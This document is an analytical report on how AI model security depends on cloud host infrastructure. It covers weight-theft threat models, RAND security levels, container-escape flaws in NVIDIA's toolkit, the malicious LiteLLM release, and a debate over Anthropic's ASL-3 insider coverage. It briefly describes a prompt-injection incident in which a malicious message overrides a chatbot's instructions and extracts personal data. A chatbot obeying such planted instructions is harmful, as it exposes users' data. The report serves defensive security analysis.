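# How AI security depends on host infrastructure, and what industry-wide defence involves

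## What an AI system runs on and who controls it

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and software behind them, from theft, tampering and disruption. Much of it concerns host infrastructure, which is everything an AI system runs on, including buildings, chips, firmware, operating systems, cloud services and supporting software. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly rent machines in data centres owned by cloud providers and build on software that outsiders write and maintain. Google trains models and also runs a cloud, so it owns more of its host infrastructure than most.

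Security engineers usually sort possible harms by whether they affect a system's secrecy (who can read it), integrity (whether anyone has altered it) or availability (whether it works when people need it). Stealing a copy of a model breaks its secrecy, sabotaging it so that it performs slightly worse breaks its integrity, and cutting the power breaks its availability.

### One question, from the screen to the building

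Suppose a user types a question into a chat assistant whose developer rents its machines. The question first reaches the application, which checks the user's account, adds the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation, and passes the text to serving software. Serving programs such as the open-source vLLM queue requests and allocate memory, with the help of a library called PyTorch.

The serving software usually runs in a container, which isolates a program from others that share the same operating system. In a rented cloud, that operating system often runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. Virtual machines let one physical server run the systems of several tenants, the customers who share a provider's machines. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The firmware, the code that starts the hardware and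 controls its parts, runs below the hypervisor.

An accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does the arithmetic that produces the answer. Large models need many accelerators working together, so intermediate results cross a network inside the data centre before the answer reaches the user. This equipment sits in a building that somebody has to power, cool, lock and staff.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Attacker's power over secrecy | Over integrity | Over availability |
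|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer, or a business building on its model | Read conversations and connected data | Change instructions or answers | Lock users out |
| Serving software | The developer runs it; outsiders write much of it | Copy the model, read every request | Swap or alter the model | Crash or stall the service |
| Container | The developer configures it; outsiders write the tools | Read what the program handles and, after an escape, its neighbours' data | Alter running code | Stop the program |
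| Operating system in the virtual machine | The developer | Read files, keys and memory | Hide code, falsify logs | Halt the system |
| Virtual machine layer | The cloud provider | Read the memory of every tenant on the server | Change tenants' systems from beneath | Pause or delete them |
| Firmware | Hardware makers write it; the cloud provider installs it | Watch from below the operating system | Survive a clean reinstall | Disable the machine |
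| Accelerator | A chip maker designs it; the cloud provider owns it | Read the model in memory | Corrupt calculations | Take computing offline |
| Network | The cloud provider, inside the data centre | Intercept unencrypted traffic | Alter or redirect it | Cut connections |
| Building | The cloud provider or its landlord | Tap or remove equipment | Attach or replace devices | Cut power or cooling |
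| Staff | Each company employs its own | Copy whatever their access allows | Misuse administrator rights | Shut systems down |

An attacker who controls a low layer of the stack generally gains power over the layers above, because each layer relies on the one beneath it. An operating system, for example, cannot reliably check the hypervisor that runs it. The developer controls the stack only down to the operating system inside the virtual machine. Some customers rent whole servers with no virtual machine layer, which gives them control of slightly more of the stack, but the provider still controls the hardware, network and building.

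### Why the model lies open in memory

The most valuable part of the stack is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), notes that training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief pays only to run the model and avoids the developer's monitoring. Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

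A developer can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while sending them over a network, so someone who steals the disk without the key can't read them. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because running it means multiplying them by numbers that represent the user's text, and multiplying encrypted weights gives a scrambled answer. Cryptographers have methods for calculating directly on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for serving a large model.

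While an AI model is in service, its weights are held in the accelerator's memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on disguising the layout of that memory, describes how the serving software loads the weights when the service starts and leaves them there for as long as it runs, because the accelerator reads them on every pass through the model. They stay unencrypted because decrypting them at each read would slow the model too much. During training, the weights keep changing and sit in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model is finished, the weights stop changing and the developer places identical copies on rented machines in many locations, so an intruder can look at the same data again and again.

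A copy of a server's raw memory can be enough to rebuild an AI model running on it. Jain and colleagues rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours, using standard serving software and prior knowledge of the model's design. Frontier models take up terabytes and the team worked on its own test machines, so the result falls well short of demonstrating theft from a working data centre. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data in use from the host's own software, reduces this risk.

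### What shared responsibility divides

Cloud companies handle the split in control through a doctrine of shared responsibility. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes AWS responsible for everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the physical security of its buildings. The customer is responsible for the operating system inside the virtual machine, the applications on it and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies. They share some duties, such as patching, which AWS does for its infrastructure and the customer does for its own systems. AWS says the customer "fully inherits" physical and environmental controls. It refers customers to its compliance documents for evidence that these controls work, so developers mostly rely on the documents rather than testing the controls themselves.

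The division of responsibility depends on the product. With a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages its data and permissions. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, extended the idea to AI. It distinguishes five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider. A company that buys a finished assistant such as ChatGPT remains responsible for its policies, its data and its staff's training. A company that rents raw machines is also responsible for the operating system, the serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring. This is the position of a frontier developer renting accelerators, which has nearly all the responsibilities a customer can have but no control over the hardware.

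CoSAI worked through an incident in which a malicious message overrides a customer-service chatbot's instructions and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such messages and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation between tenants that limits the damage. The application's developer should have filtered the input and prevented the chatbot from accessing the data, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared for incidents. Companies tend to blame one another when responsibilities are not divided in this way.

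It is less clear how much this settles. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, but its matrix of layers and service types marks the customer's role as "shared" in 11 of 20 cells, which leaves the actual division to more detailed tables and contracts. It also leaves penalties and remedies to contracts and the law. Even a good division of duties does little to keep weights secret after a failure. If the provider's neglect leads to a theft, the developer may have a strong legal claim, but that won't remove the thief's copy of the model.

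### The attackers and their routes

How much protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. The table condenses the attacker definitions as reprinted in RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

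| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
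| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state help |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the class of attacker set for its level, or most of that class's efforts. It defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its class's efforts.

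The same report listed 38 methods of attack in nine classes. Several are the staple of ordinary computer crime:

- running unauthorised code on a machine
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access-control system itself
- going around the main defences, for instance through a forgotten and less protected copy of the weights.

One class of attack is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and imitating a model by querying it many times. The other four classes are unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical entry, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier's software, hardware or service. Human intelligence here means bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

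A host's cables, buildings, products or employees can give attackers a way in for any of these last four classes of attack. The experts disagreed most about how feasible these four are, but largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion. So the risk a developer takes on from its host is probably harder to estimate than the risk in its own systems.

The host's role changes as the security level rises. At SL1, RAND considered the host helpful because a small organisation gets decent protection simply by using a modern cloud. By SL3, suppliers' security has to match the developer's own, and this includes suppliers of air conditioners. At SL4, the most critical points can no longer rely on general-purpose hardware, which may mean setting up data centres differently. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the necessary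 measures might take about five years. In a later report, RAND proposed purpose-built data centres for running models at SL5.

The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies do not publish their levels, so there is little public evidence of where they stand. Thiergart, who co-led an industry task force on SL5, informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that.

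The scale originally covered only the theft of weights. It still leaves out sabotage, which Thiergart expected to become more tempting as rival countries' models become equally capable and AI speeds up AI research. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added matching levels for the know-how behind a model and counted 44 methods of attack. Know-how is harder to protect because a useful research idea may fit into a short conversation, whereas a developer can confine weights to a few guarded servers.

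### The arithmetic of dependence

A simple calculation shows how a host limits what a developer can achieve alone. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker reaches the weights through the developer's own layers in a given year, and *h* the chance that one reaches them through the host. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), and so

total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

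As an illustration, if *a* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.05, the total risk is 14.5%. If the developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 9.75%, a reduction of about a third. If it eliminates its own risk, 5% remains, which it cannot reduce by spending more on its own layers. Small risks also add up across suppliers, so ten independent risks of 1% each come to 9.6%.

The formula fits RAND's description of the problem, in which different classes of attack can often serve as independent paths to the weights, and extra investment against one does not make up for a gap in another. It probably overstates how much the developer's own defences help, because attackers choose their route. If better defences at the developer push attackers towards the host and *h* rises to 0.07, halving *a* reduces the total only to 11.65%.

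Independence is a strong assumption, because the same flawed program may run on both the developer's systems and the host's, or one determined state may attack both. In general, the chance of at least one breach is *a* + *h* minus the chance that both fail together, which is 0.5% under independence. If every breach through the host coincided with one through the developer's own layers, that overlap would be 5% and the chance of at least one breach would drop to 10%. Correlation thus lowers the total, because the failures tend to happen together, but the total cannot fall below *h*.

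When safety depends on two barriers, correlated failures make it more likely that both will fail. Suppose an attacker has to defeat both the host's protection of a disk and the developer's encryption of its contents, and that these fail 5% and 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail 0.5% of the time. If they are fully correlated, both fail 5% of the time, which is ten times as often. This is why RAND asked for *independent* layers of security, two at SL3 and four at SL4.

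Risks can also be correlated across companies. If two developers each face the 14.5% risk above, use separate hosts, and have fully independent risks, the chance that both lose their weights in the same year is about 2.1%. If they share one host, and a breach there exposes every tenant, the chance is 5.95%. Each developer's own risk is 14.5% in both cases, so neither would see the difference by looking only at itself.

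## Flaws in shared software: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and LiteLLM

Two developers that rent from different clouds can still suffer the same breach if both clouds run the same software. Services at all the major cloud providers use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to connect containers to NVIDIA's accelerators, and many applications use LiteLLM, an open-source library, to send requests to AI models. Both had serious security failures between 2024 and 2026. The toolkit's failures came from programming mistakes, while criminals caused LiteLLM's by adding malicious code to a release. Installing updates quickly is the usual protection against programming mistakes, but customers who did so with LiteLLM risked installing the malicious code.

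### How a container escape exposes other tenants

A container normally keeps a program away from the host's hardware, but an AI program needs the accelerator. When a container starts, part of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and gives the container access to the host's drivers and accelerators. During this setup, it processes data supplied with the container, and in a rented cloud a stranger may have written that data. If the toolkit doesn't check it carefully enough, the stranger's code can break out of the container and run on the host with full rights, which is called a container escape.

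The damage from a container escape depends on how the cloud provider separates its tenants. If different tenants' containers share one operating system, an attacker who escapes can read all their files and memory, including model weights. If each tenant's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, the attacker reaches only their own virtual machine and must still break through the hypervisor to reach other tenants.

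### Three flaws in the toolkit

The cloud security company Wiz, which Google now owns, found the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public system for numbering software flaws. Wiz rated the flaw critical and estimated that it affected over 35% of cloud environments. Apostol (2024), in *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments*, reported that Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaw on 1 September 2024. NVIDIA released a patch on 25 September.

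The September patch was incomplete, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* warned that systems with the update might still be open to escapes. Wiz had flagged the same gap, now tracked as CVE-2025-23359, in February 2025. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.4, although The Hacker News (2025) reported that this version was still vulnerable if an operator had switched on one optional feature. That report gave the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10, while TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* gave 8.3. A customer who installed the September patch on its first day remained exposed for at least four months, probably without knowing it.

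An attacker can use this flaw only if they can already run code inside a container. That is a real obstacle at a company that runs only its own programs, but any paying customer of a cloud provider that rents out containers can do it.

Wiz found another escape, CVE-2025-23266, and reported it to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. Wiz published its technical account, *NVIDIAScape*, on 17 July, so operators had two days to update before the details became public. The flaw scored 9.0 for severity and affected versions up to 1.17.7. For operators who could not update at once, NVIDIA described how to switch off the faulty feature. Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments.

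These percentages probably overstate the danger to tenants, because many environments that run the toolkit presumably run only their owner's containers. Wiz saw the greatest danger in managed services where customers run their own containers on shared accelerators. Wiz also sells tools for finding such flaws. Still, its researchers had earlier shown that similar escapes gave access to sensitive customer data at the AI hosting service Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

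It is harder to tell whether criminals have used the toolkit's flaws. In the official record, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". But CISA made this assessment on 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz's account appeared, so it doesn't cover later attacks.

Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers alone to separate tenants, and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. RAND calls for independent layers of security for the same reason. The toolkit had three serious flaws in under a year, and operators that prepare for a fourth will lose much less from it.

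### The malicious LiteLLM release

LiteLLM saves programmers from writing separate code for each AI company's service. Most get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of software packages for the Python programming language. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

Before attacking LiteLLM, a criminal group called TeamPCP had attacked other tools that programmers use to build and check software. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, then the JavaScript package store npm and the security firms Aqua Security and Checkmarx. The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March 2026.

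LiteLLM's developers automatically checked their code with Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they believed the compromise started with Trivy. The attackers obtained a credential for publishing on PyPI and used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, bypassing the project's normal release process. The public source code stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

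The malicious versions searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Some of the people exposed had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, install it automatically. According to PyPI, this kind of attack spreads because some of the stolen credentials belong to people who publish other packages, which the attackers can then compromise too. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

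A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the release. Trend Micro explained that the code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the release to PyPI, said that the project owner's account had closed the public warning on the code-hosting site GitHub and that hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account as well.

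The two main accounts disagree about how long the release was available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, while PyPI said 2 hours 32 minutes, including 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported the problem. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because it counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be only 68,000 installations of all versions combined in 40 minutes. In 2 hours 32 minutes there would be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations simply fetched the newest version. There were surely far fewer victims than downloads, since one company's automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

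LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and stopped all releases. They published a clean version on 30 March using a rebuilt release system.

### Mercor and its clients

Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and that outside specialists were investigating.

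Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported the gang's figure as hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to contain workplace messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers thought that TeamPCP had begun working with the gang, which would explain how credentials stolen through LiteLLM ended up in an extortion attempt, but this is still an inference.

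AI developers had reason to worry about their training methods as well as their data. A supplier like Mercor may learn what skills a developer is trying to teach a model and how the developer wants experts to judge its answers. The Next Web (2026) argued that competitors can replicate a dataset more easily than a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered this sort of know-how harder to protect than weights, and several rival developers had entrusted theirs to Mercor.

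Mercor's clients reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor and investigated, a spokesperson confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but the article still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor was by then in early talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation, so the breach does not seem to have deterred investors much.

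Mercor's contractors had no say in what software the company used. At least seven class-action lawsuits allege that the breach exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

### What a careful customer could have done

Customers had two good defences against the LiteLLM release that didn't need anyone else's cooperation. One is a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a fingerprint of its contents, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was not affected. The other is a cooldown, a setting that blocks any package release published within a chosen period, such as the past three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, because PyPI blocked each in under four hours.

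A cooldown helps only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. PyPI relies on outside researchers who scan new packages, but people noticed the LiteLLM attack because computers were crashing, and more careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer than three days. Cooldowns also delay security fixes. PyPI recommends combining them with a scanner that identifies urgent fixes, and some update tools already exempt these fixes from the wait.

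Waiting to update the NVIDIA toolkit only prolonged the exposure. Customers that ran their own hosts could install each patch on the day it appeared, switch off the faulty feature and refuse containers from sources they didn't trust. But no patch was available in the 24 days after Wiz's first report or the 59 days after its third, and for months after the first patch, customers could wrongly believe they were protected. Separate virtual machines would have limited the damage throughout. In a managed service, the provider runs the toolkit, so tenants couldn't patch it or change the isolation, and their only real choice was which provider and product to buy.

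Other protections could come only from suppliers. Only NVIDIA could issue a corrected toolkit, only the cloud providers could install it on shared hosts, and only LiteLLM's developers could secure their release process. PyPI had been recommending Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lasting publishing credentials with ones that soon expire, so a stolen credential quickly becomes useless. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it after the attacks. PyPI can also block a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It blocked Telnyx this way, but the malicious release was available for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's.

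Mercor's clients could do the least to protect themselves. An AI developer that kept LiteLLM off all its own machines could still have lost data through Mercor. The most it could have done was share less data with Mercor.

### How cloud flaws get numbered, disclosed and fixed

Customers can patch only the flaws they hear about. The toolkit's flaws were public because customers also run the toolkit themselves, so NVIDIA had to tell them which versions to replace. Flaws inside a cloud provider's own services often stay private. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, follows such flaws from discovery to repair and judges the process inadequate.

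Outside researchers find many of the flaws, and the largest providers pay them for reports. Google's cloud programme had paid $3,574,399 over the past year. These programmes are voluntary, their scope and payments vary, and the providers don't have to publish what they learn. AI is now finding flaws too. Brackett cited 20 that a Google AI agent found in open-source packages and 22 that Mozilla and Anthropic found in the Firefox browser. Open-source maintainers also complain of a growing number of AI-written reports, some of them poor, which take considerable effort to check.

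A flaw that becomes public normally gets a CVE number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then adds details in its National Vulnerability Database, which feeds the tools companies use to scan their systems. NIST acknowledged in early 2025 that submissions had risen 32% during 2024 and that its backlog was still growing. By March 2026 the database held 339,010 flaws, far more than any company could treat as urgent. CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries at that date, less than half a percent of the total. This list helps companies decide what to fix first, though Brackett thought layoffs and a partial government shutdown were probably hampering CISA's work on it.

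The biggest gap is in disclosure. Providers often tell nobody about a flaw in their own service if they can fix it without any action by customers. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws, but the provider decides which flaws are critical, and that is partly a matter of judgement. A flaw without a CVE number cannot go on CISA's list, even if attackers have used it.

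Customers need to know about the flaws that providers fix quietly. A developer whose weights were on an affected machine would want to check whether anyone copied them before the repair. It would also want to compare providers' records before choosing one. Providers do have some reason to stay silent, because customers have nothing to install and thousands of entries for flaws that no longer exist would add to a database that is already behind. The brief could not estimate how much customers are missing, since nobody outside the companies can count these flaws.

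Each provider also fixes its flaws separately. Independently built clouds can share a weakness because they use the same open-source code or a similar design, yet Brackett found no systematic way to check whether a flaw in one cloud exists in the others. Wiz supports a public catalogue of known cloud flaws, but providers don't have to contribute to it.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service and recommended fuller disclosure by cloud providers, but the government dissolved it in early 2025. Brackett wants Congress to bring it back with the power to demand evidence. She also wants the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House, to lead a shared system for data on cloud flaws. Public data would put pressure on providers to fix their shared weaknesses, although disclosure alone would not oblige them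 to.

### Attacks on AI hosts in late 2026

Brackett warned that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may have less mature security than established providers, and that customers may be tempted to accept this because accelerators are scarce. Several such companies suffered intrusions in the autumn of 2026. Intrusions are only partly comparable to the toolkit's flaws, but these also exposed customers through a host.

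Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, then used that access the next day to reach Fireworks's development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Across the two breaches, they obtained billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Notion, an office software company and Fireworks customer, had to warn some of its own customers.

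In early November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) described breaches at three more companies that serve software developers. At the time, hackers were stealing credentials for AI services.

The same month, researchers found that attackers had been stealing users' prompts for months from three companies that host AI models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such hosts, dropped the three companies and removed 125 of the connections it had listed as eligible for "zero data retention", a promise that the host will not keep what users send (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). A host can keep that promise and still expose its users if an intruder copies the prompts as they arrive.

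## Trusting the cloud company: Anthropic's security commitment

The intruders at Fireworks AI and the other hosts came from outside. A host's own employees could also steal a model, and they would already have access to the building or its systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once specified which attackers it would stop, and critics have argued that it couldn't keep this promise on other companies' machines.

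### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the policy graded protections in AI Safety Levels (ASL), and more dangerous models needed higher levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established that the model needed this level.

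ASL-3 has a deployment standard against misuse of the product and a security standard against theft. The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet it, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. For example, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

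The standard covers hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. Anthropic excluded these groups because it judged that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

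An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access. In a footnote, Anthropic promised to defend against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. The promise excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state.

Anthropic added much of this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It called the change minor, but RAND's SL3 includes insiders with real access, so Anthropic had left out one of the harder attackers at that level.

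### Where the weights are

Anthropic's policy required it to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's data centre. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the discussion site LessWrong, examined whether they did. He noted that customers could use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that Microsoft had just begun to offer it too. He inferred that each of the three companies had copies of the weights in many of its data centres.

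Anthropic has since added more suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* listed SpaceX and others alongside the three cloud companies, and the trade publication Forkast reported that Anthropic leases SpaceX's Colossus data centre for about $1.25 billion a month. Neither account establishes which of the newer sites serve Claude to customers and therefore hold its weights. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic but also compete with it by developing their own AI models.

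### The case that Anthropic broke its promise

Habryka's argument runs as follows:

1. The security standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in these companies' ordinary data centres, which lack the extra precautions of the high-security clouds they run for governments.
3. Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof entry records of its own there. Even if it did, it could hardly check whether the provider had told it the truth about where its machines were.
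4. A senior executive could therefore give a team physical access to the machines and hide this from Anthropic.
5. The machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a competent team with unlimited physical access could copy them.
6. Anthropic is therefore not protected against an attacker it promised to stop.

The technical part of the argument is strong, because few security specialists would expect an ordinary server to protect its data from someone who can take it apart. The evidence about Anthropic's arrangements is less direct. Habryka pointed to a paper in which Anthropic recommended hardware protections that most data centres lack, and inferred that Anthropic's own hosts lacked them too. That is plausible, but a company may also recommend measures that its suppliers are already adopting.

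The claim that the standard covers these hosts is also open to doubt, because they might be among the ten or so groups it excludes. Habryka replied that a company needs no zero-day to copy data from its own machines. But the exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, whatever method it uses, and Google is surely capable of developing attacks with zero-days. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also applies to cloud companies, since having Claude's weights would hardly lead one to make biological weapons. Habryka's other argument, that many more than ten organisations have hacking skills like Amazon's or Google's, is harder to answer.

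He complained that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written policy, and that this made the policy a poor guide to what the company would do. He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless.

### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's help. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two replies are consistent, but they suggest that Anthropic was relying on the exclusion rather than claiming it could stop such an attack.

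Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the attack was outside the policy. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing CISA's definition. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, especially as the standard lists "internal employees". He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100.

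Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with that access, but the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights. He wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. The difference matters most for a host's technicians, who may be able to reach a machine without having permission to see what is on it.

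| Person | Habryka's reading | Footnote's wording, applied to hosts | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host employee with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Host employee who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |

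Karnofsky's reading best fits the policy's purpose. A criminal gang that bribes a technician could pass the weights to the terrorists whom ASL-3 was supposed to stop, so a standard that ignored technicians would leave a serious gap. But this reading means that Anthropic's promise depends on its hosts' ability to control their staff.

### Could a host's employee take the weights?

Anthropic required its hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own. It named nine, including role-based access, audit logs, separation of customers' systems and protection against insiders. None is specifically about physical access, although protection against insiders could include limits on it. Anthropic's threat analysis covered attacks on cloud providers, but its examples of physical attacks were office break-ins and coercion of employees.

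A single dishonest employee would face obstacles to stealing a model's weights. A large model is spread across many accelerators, and a provider can keep technicians from knowing which customer is using which machine. It can also bar the engineers who do know from entering the building. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he wasn't confident.

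In Habryka's scenario, an executive gets past these obstacles by ordering several employees to cooperate, but a larger group is more likely to be found out. If ten people took part and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting the theft, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 40%.

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data could also expose a thief. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days, which leaves time to notice and block it. The limits do much less against someone who copies the weights at the machine and carries them out on a disk, and they may do little against a host that controls the network. Since detection can't undo a theft, it works mainly by deterring people who have something to lose.

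Cloud companies would have a great deal to lose if they were caught stealing a competitor's weights. Habryka compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed or that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

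A theft ordered by an executive at one of the hosts seems unlikely. The hosts have competitive reasons to want Anthropic to fail, and one analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, and stealing from a customer is far more extreme than wanting a rival to fail. The greater danger is probably a technician working for criminals or a foreign state. Anthropic's promise covered criminals, but not a state that specifically targeted the company.

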